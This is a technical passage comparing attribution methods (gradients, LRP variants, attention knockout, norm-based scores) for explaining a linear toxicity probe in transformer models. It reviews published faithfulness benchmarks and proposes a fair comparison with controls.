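The first term comes from the word's value and the second from its key. Attention scores of 2, 1.31 and 0.21 produce the weights in the table, and gradient×input then gives −0.96 to "You", 2.56 to "stupid" and 0.19 to "liar". Subtracting 2 from every attention score leaves the weights and the head's output unchanged, but changes the gradient×input results to 0.6, 0.94 and 0.25, so "You" goes from negative to positive. AttnLRP's softmax rule has the same weakness.

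When gradient×input disagrees with knockout, the slope at the attention scores is worth computing separately. If the slope has the same sign as the knockout score, the disagreement probably comes from the value term or from the arbitrary zero point of the attention scores.

### Projecting the norm-based vectors onto w

Norm-based scores become specific to a concept after a small change. Instead of the length of the contributed vector, one takes its dot product with w:

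w·(Aⱼ W_O vⱼ) = Aⱼcⱼ

This is the fixed-attention share. When w has length one, it equals the norm-based score multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vector and w. For "You", the cosine is 0.1, so the score falls from 6 to 0.6. The vectors from "stupid" and "liar" point in the same direction as w in this example, so their scores stay at 1.5 and 0.2.

A cosine can also be negative, which makes the token's share negative. A word can score +6 by norm whether it adds 6 points of toxicity, removes 6, or has a vector irrelevant to toxicity. The norm is therefore best read as an upper limit on the word's direct contribution along any direction of length one.

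The direction-sensitive methods don't solve this problem unless they use w. Suppose the state has only two coordinates and w points along the first. The contributed vectors are about (0.6, 5.97) for "You", (1.5, 0) for "stupid" and (0.2, 0) for "liar", and their sum is (2.3, 5.97). Applied to this sum alone, ALTI gives "You" 79% of the credit, because the output points mostly the same way as that word's vector. Value zeroing with cosine distance also favors "You", with a score of 0.64 compared with 0.03 for "stupid". Both results correctly describe what shaped the head's output, but most of that output is unrelated to toxicity.

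*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes ALTI-Logit, which projects the vectors that attention adds at the last position onto a logit's direction, then uses ALTI to trace the resulting contributions back to the input tokens. A probe version would replace the logit's direction with w and stop at the probe's layer.

Only the last hop of that version would use w. Suppose a late head gets 2 points of toxicity from the comma in the sentence about the brother. ALTI would divide these 2 points according to how much each word shaped the comma's state as a whole. If the state is mostly about "brother" and only a small part of it encodes the insult, "brother" would get most of the credit for toxicity that came from "idiot". LRP avoids this error because it follows the relevant coordinates back through each layer. ALTI-Logit also leaves some of the target undistributed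 because, as Arras and colleagues point out, it doesn't trace MLP outputs back to the tokens.

### Links and routes

In a full model, methods may also disagree because knockout at the reading position tests only the direct link from a source token to that position, while gradient×input at the embeddings estimates the token's effect through every route. If information from "idiot" reaches the full stop through the comma, blocking the direct link from "idiot" may not change the toxicity score, even though replacing the word would remove most of it.

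Geva and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in GPT-2. They blocked the last position from attending to all but one token of a subject's name. The prediction usually survived if the token left open was the last one in the name. If it was an earlier one, the prediction typically lost 50–100% of its probability. The earlier tokens help identify the subject, but the model had already collected their information at the end of the name.

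To test the word itself, one can block every later position from attending to it in all layers up to the probe. This comes closer to leave-one-out, though the word still occupies its place in the sequence. The block has to include the first layers, because if it starts at layer 5, information about "idiot" that the comma's position picked up in layer 2 can still reach the probe.

Geva and colleagues describe such leakage as a limitation of their method and block several neighbouring layers at once to reduce it. They used windows of 9 layers in GPT-2, which has 48, and 5 layers in GPT-J, which has 28. With a one-layer window in GPT-2, blocking the tokens that expressed the relation, such as "is owned by", had no significant effect, while wider windows produced larger drops. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, but also note that blocking more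 links prevents the model from combining information properly.

A knockout score thus depends on the window of layers as well as the token. Gradients have no window setting, and a first-order gradient estimate for a window is the sum of the estimates for its layers. If knocking out the whole window has a much larger effect than the sum of the one-layer knockout effects, the layers probably hold copies of the same information.

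Norm-based scores need a rule for combining layers, and the residual connection makes this difficult. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends norm-based analysis to include the residual connection and layer normalization. In BERT-type models, the vectors that attention brought in from other positions made up considerably less than half of the combined length. Attention rollout instead assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection.

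Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues object that a small share for attention in one layer doesn't mean that the model mixes little information. The residual connection carries forward a state that already contains what earlier layers gathered from the context. So for a probe at the full stop, a one-layer norm map may give the full stop most of the credit because its residual vector is long, even though much of the toxicity in that vector may have come from "idiot" several layers earlier.

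### Redundant words and later responses

Knockout and gradients can both miss important words when several words supply the same information. Edin and colleagues give an example with three tokens that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Blocking either of the first two tokens moves its attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. They call this shift attention self-repair. Blocking both tokens reduces the output to 0.

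They compare the situation to a firing squad in which either of two soldiers would have killed the prisoner. If only one soldier is stopped at a time, the prisoner still dies, so neither seems responsible. The capped sum had the same redundancy, but here it arises inside softmax. The fixed-attention share is 0.5 for each of the two tokens.

Partial redundancy is enough to distort the results. In the sentence about the brother, the late head drew 2 points from the comma (weight 0.5) and 1 from "idiot" (weight 0.2). Blocking the comma lowers the head's contribution by 1 point, and blocking "idiot" lowers it by 0.5. Blocking both removes all 3 points, twice the 1.5-point sum of the separate effects.

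Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in several language models, using logits as targets. They examined the 1% of attention weights that mattered most and counted cases where all tokens with more than 1% of the attention had nearly equal effects on the logit. Every input had such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but blocking the two largest attention scores together consistently had more effect than expected from blocking each one separately.

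Tokens with different value vectors can be redundant for a probe, because only their projections on w have to match. For example, "stupid" and "liar" might be interchangeable in a toxicity score despite having very different meanings, while a truthfulness probe on the same head could easily score them differently. Redundancy therefore depends on the concept, so knockout results for a logit don't show how much to expect for w.

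Edin and colleagues approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together by modifying the backward pass, where they recompute softmax at a higher temperature and use its slope. The higher temperature makes the weights more equal. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the contributions are 1, 1 and 0. The slope at either of the first two scores is 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the slope rises to about 0.03, ignoring a constant factor. They acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. A reviewer who plans to delete only one word needs the separate effect, even if it is zero.

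An intervention can also change what other parts of the model do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Later components can also do worse without the head, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

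*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a case in GPT-2 small in which three heads copy a person's name to the output. It removed these heads and found that the contributions of later heads changed to compensate. Two heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they suppressed the name less when there was less of it to suppress.

A toxicity score could behave the same way. If an early head adds 3 points and a later head responds by subtracting 1, blocking the early head lowers the score by 2. The early head's fixed-attention share is 3, because that share measures only what the early head wrote. An ordinary gradient also includes the later head's response, but only to first order.

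Fewer layers can produce such responses when the target is a probe in a middle layer than when it is a logit, because the probe is closer to the blocked link. Normalization also matters less if the probe reads the unnormalized state. A logit is computed after a final normalization, which enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears, but no such step comes between the last write and the probe. So for links close to the probe, the one-head formula should be more accurate for s than for a logit, unless many heads change at once.

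### Attention sinks and unfamiliar states

Suppose an attention sink at the start of the text has an attention weight of 0.9 and adds nothing along w, while "idiot" has a weight of 0.1 and would add 5 at full weight. The head then contributes 0.5 along w. Blocking the sink moves all the attention to "idiot" and raises the head's contribution to 5, so the sink's knockout score is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The sink's fixed-attention share is 0, and its norm-based score is also close to 0 if its value vector is short.

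The sink matters in the sense that it keeps the head nearly inactive, but a heatmap that shows the start of the text as strong evidence against toxicity would confuse most readers.

Much of a phrase's apparent effect can come from the first position in the text. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, the largest drop from blocking the subject's tokens was 60%, but only 40% when the first position was left open. In GPT-J, blocking the other tokens in layers 5–20 lowered the probability by about 20%, but by less than 5% when the first position was left open. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) keeps the first token available during its interventions so that the model keeps working fairly normally. The same precaution makes sense for a probe, with a separate test of the first word if it might express the concept.

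An experiment on a robot-control model shows that the local formula can predict the final result poorly. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the marker at the start of the model's input. In one early layer, the marker received 78% of the attention, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for words. Blocking the marker would multiply the other tokens' weights by about 4.5, whereas zeroing its value removes only a short vector, so blocking looks like the larger disturbance in that layer.

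Value zeroing changed the robot's planned actions by a median of 0.238, compared with 0.036 for blocking. Swapping in the marker's value from a different scene changed them by only 0.003. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the value acts roughly as a constant that the model relies on. Blocking might do less damage because it mostly rescales the other contributions, and later normalization can undo some of that rescaling. The experiment measured effects on a robot's actions rather than on a concept direction, but a norm-based score for this marker would clearly have been misleading.

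Knockout results are hard to interpret because the model never had a zero value at that position during training. Blocking a link can also produce a state unlike any in the probe's training data. The probe still returns a number for that state, so a change in s may reflect the damage more than a loss of toxicity. Norm-based scores and fixed-attention shares avoid this problem because they use only the actual run, but they don't predict the effect of any change.

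Replacing a value is often a milder test than zeroing it. Zheng and colleagues took values from another run, rescaled them to the original length and left the attention weights unchanged. For a probe, the replacement could come from "My brother is an angel, and he never listens", without the rescaling. In a single head that writes straight to the probe, the score then falls by

Aⱼ(cⱼ − cⱼ′)

where cⱼ′ belongs to the replacement. This compares the word with a realistic alternative, and any component that both values share cancels out. The combination of a new value with old attention weights can still be unusual, so it helps to make the same replacement in harmless texts and see how much s moves there.

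## Measured agreement between the methods

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by checking whether the scores match the effect of removing each token by itself, whether removing tokens in order of their scores changes the target quickly, or whether the highest scores fall on tokens that should matter. These tests can rank the same methods differently. Almost all published results are for logits or class outputs.

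### What each test favours

You et al. measure agreement with leave-one-out. They block one token at a time with BERT's attention mask, record how much the logit of the predicted class drops, and compute the Pearson correlation between these drops and the attributions. They do this for every text and average the results. A high correlation means that tokens with large attributions also have large effects when blocked alone, but it doesn't measure the effect of blocking several tokens together.

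A deletion curve does include joint effects. One removes the highest-scoring token, then the next, and so on, recording the target after each step. If the attributions are good, the target falls quickly, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens first should keep it high longest. Subtracting the average of the first curve from the average of the second gives what is here called the deletion gap, which is about zero for a random order. An insertion curve starts from a blank text and adds tokens back. These curves depend only on the order of the tokens, so doubling one token's attribution makes no difference if its rank stays the same.

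Overlap tests check, without removing any tokens, whether the highest-scoring tokens match labelled ones, such as the subject of a verb. They assume that the model uses the tokens a person would use, so a method that always highlights plausible words can pass even if the model ignores those words.

A small example shows how far the tests can diverge. Suppose a text contains two insults and one mildly rude word, and its toxicity score is

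s = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.2 x₃

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The full text scores 1.2. As with the capped sum, leave-one-out gives the insults 0 each, and it gives the rude word 0.2. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so its correlation with leave-one-out is −1, the worst possible. The deletion curves favour it all the same:

| Words removed in order of | Score after each removal | Average (lower is better) |
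|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients: insult, insult, rude word | 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out: rude word, insult, insult | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 |

Removal tests tend to favour methods that also remove tokens. If the test is itself leave-one-out, the leave-one-out method has a correlation of 1 with it by definition. A method that masks tokens in the same way as the test also shares the test's side effects. If masking a token produces a state unlike any in training and the score jumps, the jump appears in both results and counts as agreement. Attention knockout would have this advantage in a test that blocks attention, but less of it in a test that swaps words. The advantage depends on a close match, so a method that removes tokens one at a time can still do badly when the test removes several together.

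### Two LRP variants on BERT

You et al. tested five methods on versions of BERT-base fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The datasets were SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. The attribution targets were class logits.

| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
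| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap. AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens that matter most. Removing its top-ranked tokens first lowers the average logit to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP is better at finding tokens that don't matter, since removing its lowest-ranked tokens first keeps the average at 1.00, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP.

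Leave-one-out has a smaller deletion gap than either LRP variant, and on IMDB its gap is only half as large as theirs. Redundancy is a likely reason, since a long review usually repeats its verdict. The IMDB comparison isn't quite even, however, because the deletion curves there are computed by removing blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removes one token at a time.

AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP on SST is too small to support a conclusion. You et al. also combined the two methods. With attention held constant in layers 2 to 12 and AttnLRP's rules used only in layer 1, the deletion gap was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for plain CP-LRP, which holds attention constant in every layer. Changing the rule in layer 1 alone therefore made a difference almost five times as large as the one between the two published methods.

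Treating attention as constant in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above CP-LRP's correlation. Doing the same in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. AttnLRP's softmax rule therefore lowers this correlation mostly in the upper half of the network.

You et al. scaled each map to sum to one, which may partly explain the near-zero correlations for integrated gradients. If they divided each map by its total, a negative total would reverse every sign in the map and turn a positive correlation negative. Integrated-gradients totals can easily be negative because they equal the output for the input minus the output for a baseline. Probe scores can also be negative, so a test on a probe should skip this scaling, which Pearson correlation doesn't need.

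### The earlier results on Llama 2

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and reported that it performed much better than CP-LRP. They tested the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by replacing tokens with a baseline value and measuring the area between the two deletion curves. They computed attributions for the class output on IMDB and the next-word logit on Wikipedia.

| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
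|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Positive attention×gradient, multiplied across layers | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |

AtMan suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time and measures the change in the output, so it is the method in this table most similar to attention knockout. It is another removal method that does poorly on a removal test, in this case on IMDB. Redundancy in the long reviews is again a plausible cause, though AtMan also needs a probability as its target, while the other methods explained the raw output.

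These results don't contradict the finding on BERT, because they don't include correlation with leave-one-out, the measure on which CP-LRP had its clear advantage. The models also differ. Llama 2 has gated MLPs, which BERT lacks, and the two variants treat them differently, so the gap between the variants doesn't come from attention alone.

An overlap test in the same paper shows that the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP depends on the model's architecture. Achtibat and colleagues asked two models questions about a passage and checked whether the token each method scored highest was inside the correct answer. In Mixtral, which has gated MLPs and uses a softmax to route tokens between groups of MLPs, the token was inside the answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. In Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%.

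*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared AttnLRP, CP-LRP and plain gradients on 60 mistakes made by a language model, using each method to explain why the model chose one token over an alternative. AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed comparably, and plain gradients were less faithful.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues used a grammatical task whose answer is usually clear to test overlap. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and used a parser to identify the verb's subject. The target was the logit of the form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. They kept only the sentences the model got right.

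This target resembles a probe score more closely than a single logit does. The difference between two logits is

(u_p − u_o) · Norm(h)

where u_p and u_o are the unembedding vectors of the preferred and the other verb form. It measures the final state along one direction, roughly "singular rather than plural", but at the top of the network and after the last normalization.

The table gives the share of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. CP-LRP is the variant that the paper calls LRP.

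| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

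AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit came first and CP-LRP second. Gradient norms matched AttnLRP on BERT but were barely better than random on Llama. The ranking changed between model families even though the task and the target stayed the same, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. How the methods rank on one family is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank for a probe on another.

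Arras and colleagues also scored each token by sign, counting it as correct if a subject token had positive relevance and any other token had zero or negative relevance. ALTI-Logit and the LRP variants did worse than random because they gave positive relevance to many words outside the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude that sign is the wrong thing to test. For a toxicity probe, too, a small positive value on "brother" doesn't mark the word as toxic.

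Overlap tests also depend heavily on their labels. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit got a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the correct subjects. A score of 1 would mean that a subject token always ranked first.

### Agreement with replacing internal states

Token removal is a rather blunt intervention. Activation patching replaces one component's output with the value it has on a second prompt and measures the change in the target. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient:

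(activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep this formula but replace the gradient with the coefficient from LRP's rules. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The target was a difference between two logits, and the sources were internal components rather than input tokens. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for plain gradients and then for LRP coefficients.

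| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

LRP helped most on MLP outputs and the residual stream. Gradients did slightly better than LRP on attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Neither method did very well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

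The experiment doesn't show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better, because it used no special rule for attention. The improvement came from the rules for normalization and activation functions, plus the equal split for gated MLPs in the Qwen and Gemma models. CP-LRP and AttnLRP treat normalization and activation functions the same way, so the result supports the rules they share.

One can also apply the formula to a probe with a matched prompt. If the "angel" sentence is the second prompt, multiplying the difference between the embeddings of "angel" and "idiot" by the LRP coefficient at that position would estimate the change in the probe score with one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients would need many.

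### Newer tests on decoder-only models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a serious flaw in a popular kind of removal test: methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. This happens because the test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient methods about 20 and value zeroing 8. Random scores got 0.132 on the measure of how well the kept words preserve the output, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089 and value zeroing at 0.032.

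The paper corrects this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. With this correction, all the real methods beat random scores at preserving the output, but none was clearly best. The results for removing important words were weaker. On Llama, integrated gradients got 0.864 and random scores got 0.779, but raw attention got 0.768 and value zeroing got 0.766. As published, neither raw attention nor value zeroing depends on the target. On Mistral, every method was within about 0.02 of random. The study did not include LRP or attention knockout.

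It also proposes running such tests both with attention recomputed on the altered text and with attention held at its original weights. The choice probably affects the ranking. Frozen attention should suit CP-LRP and other fixed-attention shares, because only the content of the removed tokens can then change the score. Recomputed attention should suit leave-one-out and knockout, and it is the relevant version for a reviewer who wants to know what would happen if the prompt were different.

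*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) carries an unembedding vector backward through the model, as one would the concept direction w. By default, the method gives half the weight to an attention head's values and a quarter each to its queries and keys. It uses the same fractions as AttnLRP and also follows it for the softmax step.

The test on Llama-3.1-8B set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, or those of all the other tokens, and measured the probability of the right answer. The table gives the difference between the two probabilities in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

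| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Average attention did nearly as well as the new method on reading comprehension, where the answer is in one short span. It did much worse than the new method on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. A toxicity benchmark made only of sentences with one obvious insult could likewise make a weak method look good.

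Jantsch and colleagues then varied the weights. Token attributions for factual completion were best when the content pathways (the attention values and the ungated part of the MLP) received 50–70% of the weight. Giving them all of the weight, which amounts to holding attention and gates constant as CP-LRP does, worked less well. This is some evidence for sending part of the relevance through queries and keys when the target is a logit.

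A comparison of the method with activation patching on 1,024 attention heads gave a Pearson correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. Token attribution has the same problem on long prompts, where most words barely change the score.

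### What carries over to a probe

None of these comparisons used a probe direction as its target. The LRP rules also apply to a probe direction, because they don't depend on the starting vector. The results that show an implementation or a test to be faulty apply too, but the rankings are less certain to hold.

Attribution from a probe in a middle layer doesn't pass through any later layers. In You and colleagues' experiment, holding attention constant in BERT's first six layers accounted for only 0.07 of the 0.30 difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP in correlation with leave-one-out. A probe at layer 6 involves only those six layers, so CP-LRP's advantage could be much smaller there. This is an extrapolation, because the relevance in the experiment had already passed through the upper layers under AttnLRP's rules before it reached layer 6. Gradients also have fewer layers in which to become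 noisy, so gradient×input may trail LRP by less for an early probe than for a logit.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence that gradients work well over short distances. Li set one sparse feature to zero in Pythia-70M and used gradients to predict how the features one layer later would change. The median error was 74% of the true change when Li assumed that the same features stayed active, but only 12% when Li recomputed which features would be active. Most of the error therefore came from selecting the active features, a step that a linear probe doesn't have. The test covered one layer and a single token position, so it leaves out attention between tokens.

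The target also determines which parts of the model matter. When Palit and colleagues removed the features behind the next-token logit, the toxicity score hardly changed, so a method that handles those features well may not handle the ones behind the toxicity score. For truthfulness, the two sets of features overlapped more, so rankings from logits might transfer better.

No published study appears to have applied gradients, LRP, attention knockout and norm-based scores to the same probe direction. The closest are Goldberg and colleagues' comparison of nine methods on a sarcasm direction, which omits LRP and attention knockout, and CaFE's insertion tests on features of an image model.

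### A fair comparison on one direction

To fill this gap, a comparison would use the same w, layer and reading position for every method, and end the text at that position. Every method would score the same units, preferably whole words, with the scores of a word's tokens added together. Knockout should block attention to a word from all later positions and in all layers up to the probe, because blocking only the direct link to the full stop would still let information from the word reach it through the positions in between. Norm-based scores should be included both as published and projected onto w, to show how much difference the direction makes.

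The curves should track the raw probe score, without the sigmoid. Subtracting one deletion curve from the other cancels any constant in the score, so the arbitrary zero doesn't matter. The length of w still affects the result, but dividing by the usual score gap between toxic and harmless texts makes different probes comparable. Words should preferably be replaced rather than deleted, since deletion shifts all later positions, and the token at the reading position should be left unchanged. Using two kinds of replacement, such as a neutral word and a blocked token, would show whether a method wins only when the test resembles it.

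For signed methods, it is worth testing whether the signs are right. If they are, replacing the words with the most negative attributions should raise the score. It makes sense to report correlation with leave-one-out both for all words and for only those with a noticeable effect, because the many inert heads distorted the ranking in Jantsch and colleagues' test. Testing pairs of words as well would show which methods handle redundancy.

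Any settings, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or the layers for knockout, need to be chosen on separate prompts. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their benchmark partly because users cannot tune it without known answers.

#### Controls

Random directions are a useful control but easy to misread, because a good attribution method should explain the score along a random direction as faithfully as it explains toxicity. Both scores are dot products with the hidden state. The maps, however, should differ. To test this, one can order the words by the map for a random direction and draw the deletion curve for the toxicity score. If this ordering works as well as the one from the toxicity map, the method has found words that strongly influence the state in general, not toxicity in particular. Published norm-based scores automatically fail this control because they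 give the same map for every direction.

A probe trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control than a random direction. It uses the same texts and the same fitting procedure, so its w picks up the same quirks of the data, but its accuracy on new texts should be close to 50%. If its map also ranks "idiot" highest, that word's high score on the real probe's map isn't good evidence that the real probe has learned about insults.

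Randomizing the model's weights tests the attribution method rather than the probe. The test keeps w and the text fixed and replaces the trained weights below the probe with random ones, one layer at a time. If the attribution map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the words themselves or their positions. This would be a good check for implementations known to favour the first token, as LXT does on Qwen 3.

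#### Prompts with known answers

The test prompts should include words whose role is known in advance. Pairs such as "idiot" and "angel" are a good start, with the insult at different positions in the sentence. Some prompts should contain two insults, some should negate or quote one, and some should contain none. Checking first that s changes when each labelled word is swapped would avoid the kind of labelling error that Arras and colleagues found.

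Even correct labels only mark words related to the concept, but a probe may respond to something else. Planting a cue in the training data avoids this problem. Suppose one adds the word "today" to most of the toxic training texts and few of the harmless ones, then trains the probe. If replacing "today" in a harmless sentence lowers the probe's score, the probe relies on that word, and a faithful method has to highlight it even though it has nothing to do with toxicity. A test that measures overlap with labeled insults would wrongly penalize that method.

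#### Cost

The table gives the main cost of explaining one score for a text with n source tokens. All passes stop at the probe's layer.

| Method | Model passes |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input, attention×gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients with m steps | about m forward, m backward |
| Norm-based scores | 1 forward, plus the vector lengths |
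| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward |
| Attention knockout, leave-one-out | n + 1 forward |

Backward passes need more memory because the program has to keep every layer's activations. Achtibat and colleagues note that LRP can recompute some of them during the backward pass, which requires a second forward pass. Memory then grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

For the eleven-token sentence about the brother, leave-one-out takes 12 forward passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 20 steps. The difference between methods becomes important for long prompts. Jantsch and colleagues took 129 seconds to explain a set of reading-comprehension examples with their backward method and 5,371 seconds with activation patching. A reviewer with a long flagged prompt could therefore use one backward pass to pick ten candidate words, then replace each one and measure the probe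 score directly.
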